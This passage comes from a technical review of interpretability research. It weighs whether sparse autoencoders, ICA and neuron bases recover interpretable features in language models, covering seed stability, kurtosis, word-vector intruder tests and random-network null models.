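Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features when the dictionary was larger or more entries were active per example. Longer training increased the fraction. It was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU encoder, which sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty on total activity than for TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2.

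Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee accuracy, since PCA returns the same components every time but often mixes sources. In the simplest simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, only TopK recovered the planted features, so a design's stability on real activations is a poor guide to whether it finds true sources. Because the other designs missed the planted features, disagreement between seeds also can't prove that the data lack a unique answer. Paulo and Belrose attribute this disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima where training can settle.

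The unshared features, called orphans, are often interpretable. The auto-interpretability score measured how well a feature's explanation distinguished 100 passages where the feature was active from 100 where it wasn't. Features found with more seeds scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, was active on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The researchers picked this pair for its large contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a feature can have a clear meaning and still depend on the seed.

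If sparsity makes features identifiable, sparser features should recur more reliably across seeds. The evidence is mixed. The most frequently active features appeared with every seed and the rarest with only one, which may be because rare features have few training examples. But many features that appeared with only one seed were active more often than features that all the SAEs shared.

### What each SAE design can represent

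Changing an SAE's design can also change which features it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every SAE encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and may miss concepts arranged differently.

An entry in a ReLU SAE is active when a weighted sum of the activation exceeds a threshold. The boundary between active and inactive is flat, so the entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK instead keeps the entries with the largest weighted sums. If these sums have no added constants, doubling the activation doubles all of them and TopK keeps the same entries, so it separates concepts by angle and not by length.

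Suppose a model represents praise along one direction, with strength 1 for mild praise and 3 for strong praise. A ReLU entry with a threshold of 2 would be active only for strong praise. A TopK SAE would activate the same entries for both, at different strengths. TopK also gives every example the same number of active entries, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. If some need one dimension and others need ten, a fixed number will be too high for some examples and too low for others.

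*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by all these designs, that a concept is a direction. A concept could instead be a point or a continuous shape, such as the circle of hues from the previous section. A standard SAE can cover a circle with a few entries that span its plane. A method that treats concepts as points would place landmarks around the circle and describe each example as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. If the hues are evenly spread, rotating all the landmarks by ten degrees would fit the data equally well, so different seeds could produce different sets. Paulo and Belrose suggest a similar explanation for some of the disagreement they found.

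### The network's own neurons

A neural network also comes with a set of axes that no search has chosen. In many of its layers, the network multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, applies a function $\sigma$ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix $V$:

$$\text{output}=V\,\sigma(Wx).$$

Each entry of $\sigma(Wx)$ is the activation of one neuron. If $\sigma$ were the identity, the neuron axes would be arbitrary, because one could rotate $Wx$ by any rotation $Q$, undo the rotation in $V$, and get the same output.

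With a real nonlinearity this no longer works. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and $Wx=(1,-1)$. ReLU turns this into $(1,0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$, so the rotated network computes a different function. Paulo and Belrose note that reordering the neurons doesn't change the function, and with ReLU neither does stretching a neuron's input and shrinking its output by the same factor.

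The architecture therefore fixes the axes up to order and scale, much as Comon's theorem does for ICA, but whatever the distribution of the data. This holds only where an elementwise nonlinearity acts. GPT-2 also carries a running total of 768 numbers from layer to layer, and no such nonlinearity acts on it directly, so the architecture does not fix its axes in this way.

A neuron isn't interpretable just because the architecture singles it out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how neural networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that is active for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation. It also relies on sparsity, because two concepts can share a neuron with little risk of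 confusion if they rarely occur together.

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network may have no more features than neurons and still place them at an angle to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to several features, as each rotated score did in the example with two coins. ICA could in principle undo the rotation if the features are independent and non-Gaussian, whereas recovering features from superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some polysemantic neurons in that model into features with clearer meanings, which suggests that the neuron axes are not always the best ones.

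Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model produce a given output. Sparse neurons aren't necessarily interpretable, but the result removes one common reason for preferring an SAE.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. The newsletter thezvi quotes his main estimate, which is about *neuron poles* and comes from "preliminary audits" of the language model Qwen3-32B. A pole is apparently one sign of a neuron's activity, which can be positive or negative in this model. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten poles have one main function, though many also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related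 functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata argues that most polysemanticity is really *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that has learned one pattern starts responding to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He now thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

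Such examples are more persuasive than a label that merely fits the top images, because "V shape" also explains when the neuron does not activate, but they are still hand-picked. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* "Do it yourself" and "iy" share a history in the network's training, but someone who knew only the label "iy" would not predict the phrase. Nanda also worries that understanding what each neuron does may not explain what neurons do in combination.

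The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same and the sample is large enough, but the tools and the standard for success have changed. thezvi makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical companion paper had not yet been published when IBTimes UK reported on it.

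The audit's result could also arise because people can find a pattern in almost anything. Cammarata says he saw the V shape after spending a few seconds wondering what one thing the neuron might detect. Someone who assumes that there is one thing will often find it. To test this explanation, the same auditors could judge random mixtures of the same neurons without knowing they were mixed. If they also found one main job in about 90% of the mixtures, the original result would be weak evidence about neurons, whereas a share near 10% would be strong evidence that training arranges meaning along the axes the nonlinearity singles out, and that finding interpretable features doesn't require a search for sparse directions. The neurons could still be sparse, in which case a sparse search might find many of the same axes.

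### Can the image and language results be reconciled?

The studies conflict partly because they measure agreement differently. Saxe and colleagues compared the kinds of filter that five algorithms learned, whereas Paulo and Belrose tested whether individual features match. Image filters might do badly on that stricter test. Brito and Gerstner ran a single neuron from 50 starting points and got edge filters at many different positions. All positions away from the border score equally well, so the filter's position depends on the starting point. If a filter's stripes repeat every 8 pixels, shifting it one pixel across the stripes lowers its cosine similarity with the original to about 0.7, and shifting it two pixels lowers it to about zero. Two dictionaries of edge filters could therefore look the same to a reader but share few features by the 0.7 rule.

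The dictionaries also differ in size. Bell and Sejnowski learned 144 filters in 144 dimensions, while the SAEs on Pythia had over 40 entries per dimension. A large dictionary can divide up the same activity in many more ways, and the higher agreement between small SAEs is consistent with this.

But these differences don't explain everything. An unmatched edge filter is still an edge filter, but an orphan in a language model usually has a different meaning from its nearest counterpart. One possible reason is that a language model has more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Another is that there is no fixed list of features, because the same activations can be divided into categories in many ways. Paulo and Belrose prefer the second explanation and describe features as useful ways of dividing activation space.

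In their experiment with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features were missing from all eight others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would have been missing. There seems to be a core of features that nearly every run finds and a large remainder that rarely recurs. The share of unique features fell slowly as seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, as one would expect if runs keep producing new divisions. But nine runs are too few to rule out a very large but fixed list of features.

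The statistical explanation is therefore most plausible for the stable core of features and for the general kind of feature that a sparse search returns. It is weaker for the remaining features, because the random seed partly determines which of them appear. Many of these are still interpretable, so a feature can be interpretable even if the data's distribution doesn't uniquely determine it.

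## How interpretable the components of word vectors and language models are

If the statistical explanation is right, the features people can interpret should be unusually non-Gaussian. Researchers have checked this on word vectors and language models by running an unsupervised method, reading the features it returns and scoring them. They did not change how any concept was distributed, so the evidence is observational, and a link between kurtosis and interpretability could come from something else that affects both.

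### Word vectors and the intruder test

Researchers applied ICA to words before word2vec and similar neural word vectors existed. In 2010, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen ran it on a word-context matrix, a table of how often each word appears near others, and found interpretable axes, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues. Musil and Mareček mention a 2005 comparison in which Väyrynen and Honkela checked such components against linguistic categories like parts of speech. They concluded that ICA matched human intuition better than singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA.

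Later work mostly uses the word-intruder test, in which a person has to pick which of five words comes from a different component than the rest. Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings. For each set of axes, they generated 1,024 questions, one for each end of every axis. The table gives the share of intruders found.

| Axes | Three human annotators | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
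|---|---|---|---|
| Original word2vec axes | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| PCA | not tested | 27% | not tested |
| ICA | 42% | 46% | 51% |

The human and GPT columns are not directly comparable. A person who guesses is right 20% of the time, but GPT-3.5 would rarely pass by guessing. It tended to pick words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked it each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required three correct answers.

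The score of 42% understates how many components are interpretable, because most have meaningful words at only one end, so about half of the questions have no good answer. If the annotators knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew the answer for about 27% of the ends, or 54% of the components if each has one meaningful end. The same calculation gives 27% for the original axes.

The original axes are a more useful baseline than guessing because they are close to arbitrary. The word2vec objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so rotating both sets together doesn't change it. The annotators still beat chance on these axes, presumably because related words have similar vectors, so the extreme words in almost any direction include some that belong together. They also found convincing patterns that weren't there. On the original axes, all three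 annotators chose the same wrong word in 12% of questions and the right word in only 9%. On the ICA components, all three chose the right word in 19% and the same wrong word in 8%.

PCA did slightly worse than the arbitrary axes. Whitened PCA and ICA differ only by a rotation, so ICA's lead shows that the choice of rotation matters a lot. Musil and Mareček also assigned each word to the component on which it scores most strongly. For roughly 70% of the components, these words gathered at one end. The larger the share of the vocabulary assigned to an end, the more often GPT-3.5 found the intruder there (a correlation of 0.65). So the interpretable components tend to be lopsided, and therefore non-Gaussian.

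Yamagiwa and colleagues used a calculation instead of a reader to test whether the intruder stands out. Their score compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words, so a value near 1 means that the intruder doesn't stand out. They tested four sets of axes for the same 300-dimensional word vectors. A form of whitening that stays close to the original axes scored 1.04, PCA 1.13, varimax 1.26 and ICA 1.57. Like ICA, varimax looks for long tails, but it uses fourth powers, so a few extreme words can influence it heavily, which may explain its lower score.

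Readers can't have produced this difference by imagining meanings that aren't there. But the score measures how close words lie in the vector space, which isn't quite the same as whether they share a meaning. If someone added one fixed vector to the vectors of a random set of words, those words would become the top words on some axis, and the intruder would lie further from them than before.

### Matching axes across languages

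The seven-language comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues is stronger evidence than it may seem, because they ran ICA on each language separately and used translations only afterwards, to pair the axes. They also tested whether the paired axes could translate words from English into five other languages.

| Method | Uses translations to fit the axes? | First collection of vectors | Second collection |
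|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | yes | 85% | 79% |
| ICA | no | 19% | 43% |
| PCA | no | 1% | 2% |

The figures are the shares of words for which the method's top choice was correct. ICA probably did better on the second collection because the languages there had already been aligned. ICA finds the right word among 50,000 a fifth of the time, which is far better than chance, while PCA rarely finds it. But Yamagiwa and colleagues call the axes nearly universal, and this success rate suggests that they are less universal than that.

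They found similar matches between word vectors and five image models, and between word vectors and BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context. One of the image models had learned from pictures paired with text, so its match with words is unsurprising, but two others that had not learned this way also matched well.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied stricter tests to three of the languages. They ran ICA ten times on each and grouped the components that recurred. Out of 300 groups, 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese passed their threshold for reproducibility. They then compared 118 components per language, looking for statistically significant matches at a false discovery rate of 1%. About a third of the components (120 of 354) matched a component in at least one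 other language, and 26 groups of matching components covered all three languages. These 26 groups had themes such as fishing, religion, film, mathematics and the army.

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.364, which measures how far the judges agreed with one another, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement. The chance agreement they report, 0.531, implies that the judges gave one of the two answers about 62% of the time, but not which one. Even if it was "similar", they rejected the match more than a third of the time.

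These results fit the statistical explanation, since people everywhere write about fishing and armies, and these topics appear in a minority of texts. The explanation fits less well if it is meant to cover all components, because most had no significant counterpart.

### Components that are not independent

Comon's theorem requires independent sources, and the components of word vectors clearly aren't independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the remaining dependence as

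$$E[S_i^2S_j^2],$$

where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the scores on two components, scaled to variance one. The value is 1 if the components are independent. It is 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 2.12 for one about organs and one about mental disorders. For dishes and a component whose top words include *statesman* and *astronomer*, it is 0.99.

Image filters showed the same energy correlation, but the cause here seems to be different. A shared scale such as contrast would raise the correlation equally for every pair of components, but here it depends on their topics. Much of the dependence between a component about DNA and one about acids comes from words that belong to both, such as *ribose*. Musil and Mareček use such overlaps by multiplying each word's scores on two components. The words with the highest product for "sound" and "animals" include *growl*, *barking* and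 *purr*.

To check the pattern more widely, Oyama and colleagues took 100 components and asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two others was more closely related to each. One option was the component's most dependent partner, and the other came from the least dependent 30%. GPT-4o mini chose the most dependent partner 69% of the time and the other option 27% of the time, and couldn't decide in the remaining cases. When the fifth most dependent partner was used instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

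So ICA can return interpretable axes even when the components violate its main assumption, independence, in a way related to their meaning. This weakens the version of the statistical explanation that relies on independence more than the version that relies on long tails, because a component can be rare and skewed whether or not it overlaps with others.

### Kurtosis and auto-interpretability scores

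*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* is the most cited early comparison for language models. It reports scores for 150 features from each method in each layer of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations.

GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature from five passages where it was highly active, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on each token of five other such passages and five random ones. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored higher than ICA components, principal components, the model's own axes and random directions, especially in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and matched the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no lead.

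The model's own axes here were the coordinates of the residual stream (the running total passed between layers), not neurons, and they scored no higher than random directions. In the layers that contain neurons, many SAE features scored higher than neurons, but many SAE entries never became active.

The dictionary features are "highly interpretable" only in a relative sense. The explanations of the first five features in the layer-1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The two highest-scoring explanations were about the digit 5 and the letter W, and the lowest-scoring was "actions performed by a subject or object".

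The researchers ruled out some design choices as explanations for the SAE's lead. SAE features still led when the test used only random passages, although all scores fell. Because SAE entries have a threshold and ICA components don't, the researchers also limited ICA and PCA to as many active components per token as the SAE had, but this closed only a small part of the gap. Dictionaries with fewer entries than dimensions gave features about as interpretable as those of large ones. SAE features therefore don't need an overcomplete dictionary to be interpretable, though a small dictionary reconstructs less of the activation.

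They also correlated the scores with the shape of each feature's distribution. The correlation with kurtosis is 0.24 in the paper's text but 0.15 in its table. The correlation with skewness is about 0.2 in both. Variance had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They reason that interference from many other features should be roughly normally distributed, so a real feature should stand out by its long tail. They think this explains why ICA was the best alternative.

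The correlation has the predicted sign but is small. Kurtosis accounts for between 2% and 6% of the variation in scores, depending on which figure is correct. Part of this may be due to how the score is calculated. If a feature is active on a single token of a passage and GPT-3.5 predicts activity on that token alone, the predicted and actual activity have a correlation of 1, whatever strength it predicts. A feature that varies smoothly across the passage scores well only if many predictions are roughly right. The calculation also pooled all layers, so if features in the early layers are both more kurtotic and easier to explain, differences between layers could produce the correlation between kurtosis and score.

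### Fitting ICA to larger models

Liu and Han argue that such comparisons underrate ICA because the usual software works poorly on language-model activations. FastICA normally requires every component to stop changing before it accepts a result. With 768 or more dimensions, a few slow or oscillating components can make it reject the result for an entire layer.

Their method first rescales every activation to the same length, as described earlier. The software then accepts a layer if at least 95% of its components have settled, and marks the rest as unstable. Otherwise, it halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure accepted 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling raised this to 8, and adding the 95% rule raised it to 10. Liu and Han used the same method on two larger models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's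 Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

They then measured the excess kurtosis of the same activations along three kinds of direction. In all three models, the activations were close to Gaussian along 32,768 random directions per layer, clearly less Gaussian along the directions in publicly available SAE dictionaries, and least Gaussian along ICA components. Because the activations had no long tails along the random directions, variation in their length can't explain the difference.

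ICA's first place mainly confirms that the fitting worked, since ICA searches for this property. The result for SAEs is more informative because their training loss contains no measure of kurtosis, though a penalty that keeps most entries inactive also favors high kurtosis. Liu and Han measured projections onto the SAE's directions without applying the encoder's cutoff. With the cutoff, the SAE's activities are zero on most tokens and would presumably have much higher kurtosis, so the ranking doesn't show that ICA's features are sparser than an SAE's.

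### Labelling 150 components

To find out how many components people can interpret, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. As before, annotators used top examples, weaker examples and test sentences. They labelled only the side of each component with the strongest score. They were able to label 142 of the 150 components, 127 with high confidence.

A second expert then wrote new test sentences for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and rated from 0 to 10 how well the results supported the label. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This check is useful but not blind, because the second expert saw each label before writing the sentences.

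Despite the high scores, some revisions changed a label's meaning considerably. The annotators had labelled one GPT-2 component "Scientific research, Citation". It scored −16.0 at the end of a formatted reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need* and only +0.1 in an ordinary sentence about the same paper. The second expert relabelled it as the full stop after a title in a list of references.

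The components also reflect the text the model has processed so far, so they can differ from a reader's interpretation. In one test paragraph, the last of four uses of *bank* is in the phrase "then a bank of earth holding the river in place". A person recognises a riverbank from the words after *bank*. GPT-2 processes *bank* before those words and just after a mention of a bank with counters and vaults, and some of the strongest components there have labels such as "Financial" and "Investment". This favours the explanation that unsupervised methods recover what the network has computed.

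Liu and Han publish the excess kurtosis and label of every sampled component but don't compare the two. Sorting the labels by kurtosis gives these counts.

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Between 1.2 and 10 | 26 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Only one of the ten components with the lowest kurtosis received a high-confidence label, compared with about 90% of the others. This is better evidence for the statistical explanation than the total of 142, because the same method produced all of these components and the same people labelled them. Once a component is clearly long-tailed, further kurtosis seems to make little difference to whether people can label it confidently, which may be one reason the correlation in the Pythia study was so weak.

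The component with the lowest kurtosis, −1.1, had no clear label either. Its kurtosis is close to that of a uniform variable, so it is non-Gaussian but not long-tailed. This single case is weak evidence that long tails matter more for interpretability than non-Gaussianity as such.

Ten components is a small sample, and the annotators may have been biased because their software displays each component's kurtosis next to its examples. An annotator who expects a low-kurtosis component to be noise may give up on it sooner.

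A more serious problem is that Liu and Han had annotators label only ICA components, with no random directions or kurtosis-matched directions from other sources for comparison. We therefore don't know how many of the 150 labels reflect ICA's choice of directions and how many reflect the annotators' skill. In Musil and Mareček's study, people found about three quarters as many intruders on nearly arbitrary axes as on ICA components, so the baseline may be well above zero. Writing a label that holds up on test sentences is harder than spotting an odd word, so random directions would probably do worse here, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if they did poorly, we still wouldn't know whether arbitrary directions with long tails are as easy to label as ICA components.

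### Why long-tailed components are easy to read

Liu and Han suggest that kurtosis predicts interpretability because long-tailed components tend to depend on very little text. To measure this, they define a component's *effective receptive field* (ERF), which is roughly the number of tokens needed to activate it.

The calculation starts with the tokens on which a component is most active, usually about 20. For each one, the researchers run the model on the token alone, then add the preceding tokens back one at a time, up to a total of eleven tokens. They stop when the component is again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign as before. The ERF is the average number of tokens this takes. A component for the word *after* has an ERF of 1, because the word alone is enough. A Gemma component for references back to one of two alternatives has an ERF of 8.6.

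Across the three models, the rank correlation between ERF and excess kurtosis ranges from −0.41 to −0.50. The top examples of a component for *after* all contain that word, but the top examples of a component that responds to a header two paragraphs earlier may have nothing in common near the active token. Of the 150 sampled components, 98 concern a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter.

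On this account, broad features could be just as real, but annotators would fail to work out what they are. Liu and Han present this as a correlation and don't claim to have shown its cause.

The measure may also exaggerate the connection. To count as recovered, a component must be among the 15 strongest out of hundreds or thousands. A long-tailed component scores very high when active, so it can lose much of its strength and stay in the top 15. One that peaks at a modest level may drop out after a small change in context, and so receive a high ERF even if it depends mostly on nearby words. As with the Pythia scores, pooling the layers could also strengthen the correlation, because early layers contain more of the local components.

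The published labels allow a rough test of whether locality is the whole explanation. In Gemma and Qwen, 18 of the sampled components are long-tailed but not local, with an excess kurtosis of at least 10 and an ERF of at least 4, and 14 of these received high-confidence labels. Only one of the few components with an equally large ERF but a kurtosis of 1.2 or less did. So kurtosis seems to predict successful labelling even among components that need context. Locality probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but there are too few components to estimate its share.

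### Tests that need no reader

*Sparse probing* also tests how well features match concepts, but without anyone having to interpret the features. It starts with texts that people have already sorted into classes, such as news articles labelled "World". It averages each feature's activity over each article, picks the few features that best separate this class from the others, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. A method for finding features does well if it concentrates the information about a class in a few of them.

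Liu and Han ran this test on eight data sets and two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs, which have far more features to choose from, and consistently better than PCA. The comparison with PCA is more relevant here because ICA and PCA contain nearly the same information if both keep all the dimensions, so a classifier that used every component should do about equally well with either. ICA's lead with a few components means that directions with long tails align better with topics people had named in advance than directions with high variance do. Liu and Han again didn't test random or kurtosis-matched directions.

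A second test, *targeted probe perturbation*, removes the features most associated with one class and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the test removed more. Dictionary size probably explains part of this. A large dictionary can spread a topic such as world news over many narrow entries, so removing ten of them leaves most of the topic in place. Liu and Han also cite a warning that this test is sensitive to its settings.

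The methods differ in more than size. On one layer of Gemma, SAEs with smaller dictionaries still did worse than ICA at sparse probing. The two methods also divide the same text differently. In the sentence about the woman at the bank, most SAE features peak on a single token, while several ICA components stay active across the words about money.

Liu and Han compared each ICA component with its closest SAE direction. Most pairs had a moderate cosine similarity, though some matches were much closer and some very weak. The GPT-2 component for *after* has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, which is also the SAE's most active feature on the component's top example. A component for *water*, which the annotators labelled with high confidence, has a similarity of only 0.10 with its nearest SAE feature. That is no higher than expected for a random direction compared with a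 dictionary of this size, and the feature is inactive on the component's top example. Two methods that both favour long tails can therefore find different interpretable features in the same layer, and neither finds all of them.

### Dense features and kurtotic noise

Many SAEs contain *dense* features, which are active much of the time even though training penalises activity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) argues that many of them reflect something the model uses, rather than being a side effect of training, as researchers have often suspected. This would mean that features can be interpretable without being sparse.

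Sun and Stolfo found that dense entries tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An entry's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two entries to describe a quantity that varies in both directions, and at least one of them will be active most of the time. They then removed the space these entries span from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense entries appeared, though more should have if training produced them regardless of the data.

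Some of the dense entries track a token's position in the text, its part of speech or the context it belongs to. Others relate to how uncertain the model's next prediction is, or promote words that begin with a particular letter. One group only reconstructs principal components, so dense entries aren't always meaningful either. The mix changes from structural features in early layers to semantic ones in the middle layers and features tied to the output in the last layers.

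These features are a clear counterexample to the claim that interpretable features must be sparse, but not to the broader claim that they must be non-Gaussian. Position in a text of fixed length, for example, has a uniform distribution, which is neither sparse nor Gaussian. A part of speech that covers a fifth of all tokens is harder to find with a search based on kurtosis, because its excess kurtosis is close to zero. Annotators who judge a feature by its 20 strongest examples may also miss dense features, since those examples are weak evidence about something that is active on half of all tokens. When studies find that interpretable features are sparse, the result may therefore partly reflect what their methods can detect.

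Other exceptions have a long tail but no clear meaning. One of the Gemma components in the audit has an excess kurtosis of 75 and responds to apostrophes, but the annotators couldn't tell which apostrophes. A Qwen component with an excess kurtosis of 184 seems to respond to a memorised string in a piece of code, but the annotators had little confidence in that label.

Tokens with extremely large activations are another likely source of meaningless long tails. If one token in a thousand had an extreme value along some direction, that direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 995, even if those tokens had nothing else in common. The Pythia researchers found a related case by accident when they searched their SAE for a feature that detects apostrophes. The most active feature mainly read from an *outlier dimension*, one of the few coordinates where the model's values are unusually large.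 Because Liu and Han rescaled the activations, their audit probably contains fewer of these components than ICA would return from raw activations. If so, the high share of labelled components is partly a result of preprocessing, which removed one known kind of meaningless long tail before the search began.

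## Tests with random networks, noise inputs and random dictionaries

Liu and Han's labelling study did not include random directions for comparison. A null model provides such a comparison. Researchers remove one supposed cause of interpretable features, repeat the analysis, and measure how far the scores fall. If the scores barely change, either the cause was unnecessary or the scores do not reflect its effect on interpretability.

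| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in a trained network | the search for features | the trained network and the text |
| Random weights | what the network learned | the text's statistics, the architecture, and one fixed vector per token |
| Noise embeddings | the tie between a token and its vector | the trained weights of the later layers |
| Frozen random dictionary | the SAE's learning of directions | the trained network, the text, and the rest of the SAE |

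Randomizing the weights doesn't change how often each word appears, and *bank* still enters the network as the same vector every time. Noise embeddings instead give each occurrence of *bank* a new random vector, so nothing in the activations identifies the word.

### Random directions in BERT

The simplest of these comparisons uses no sparse method. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers chose some directions at random and took others from single coordinates of the vector, which they call neurons. For each direction, they sorted the sentences from one source by their scores on it and took the top ten.

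Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were the ten that ranked highest along a direction or a random sample.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% |

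Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, but the patterns often changed with the source of the text. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections they began with dates, and in the novels they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources. A label based on one source would therefore often be wrong for another, and a feature with such a label isn't interpretable in the sense used here.

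The annotators were not simply imagining the patterns, since they rarely agreed on one in random samples. The top sentences really were alike, for a geometric reason. If a direction $w$ has length one, then for any two sentence vectors

$$|w\cdot x - w\cdot x'| \le \lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Sentences with similar vectors get similar scores on every direction, so when one ranks near the top, its neighbours tend to as well. BERT places related sentences close together, so the ten highest-scoring sentences can share a topic that has little to do with the direction. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, which explains why the topic changes from one source to another. Annotators may still have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 1.6 per direction and another found 0.56.

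BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each source into five bands by a neuron's score and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four sources, still far more than chance would produce.

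Liu and Han found that activations along random directions are close to Gaussian in the three models they tested. If the same is true of BERT, the top sentences for a direction can share a theme even when its activations don't have a long tail. In that case, a shared theme among top sentences from one corpus is weak evidence for any of the explanations, and a fair test has to check whether a label predicts the direction's activations on other text.

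### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Auto-interpretability scores provide such a check, at least on new passages from the same corpus. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores fall when the network has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared four versions of each. One was the trained network, and another was the same network before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian random numbers that matched each original matrix's mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and the other randomised them too.

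As a control, they also gave the trained network noise embeddings. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 dictionary entries per dimension and 32 active entries per token, and sampled 100 features from each SAE.

A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each feature. In a test called *fuzzing*, the same model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a passage. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

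In the largest model, the results for the trained network and its three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. A second test, in which the language model judged whole passages instead of marked tokens, gave similar results. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the random networks much better than those from the control. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change these findings in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

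The control helps test the reader explanation, which is that people and language models can find a pattern in any selective signal. The SAE on the control network still had only 32 active entries per token, and the language model still wrote explanations for them, but those explanations barely predicted new activity. So sparse activity and a fluent explainer are not enough to produce a good score. A feature's activity must also depend on the text in a way that an explanation can capture.

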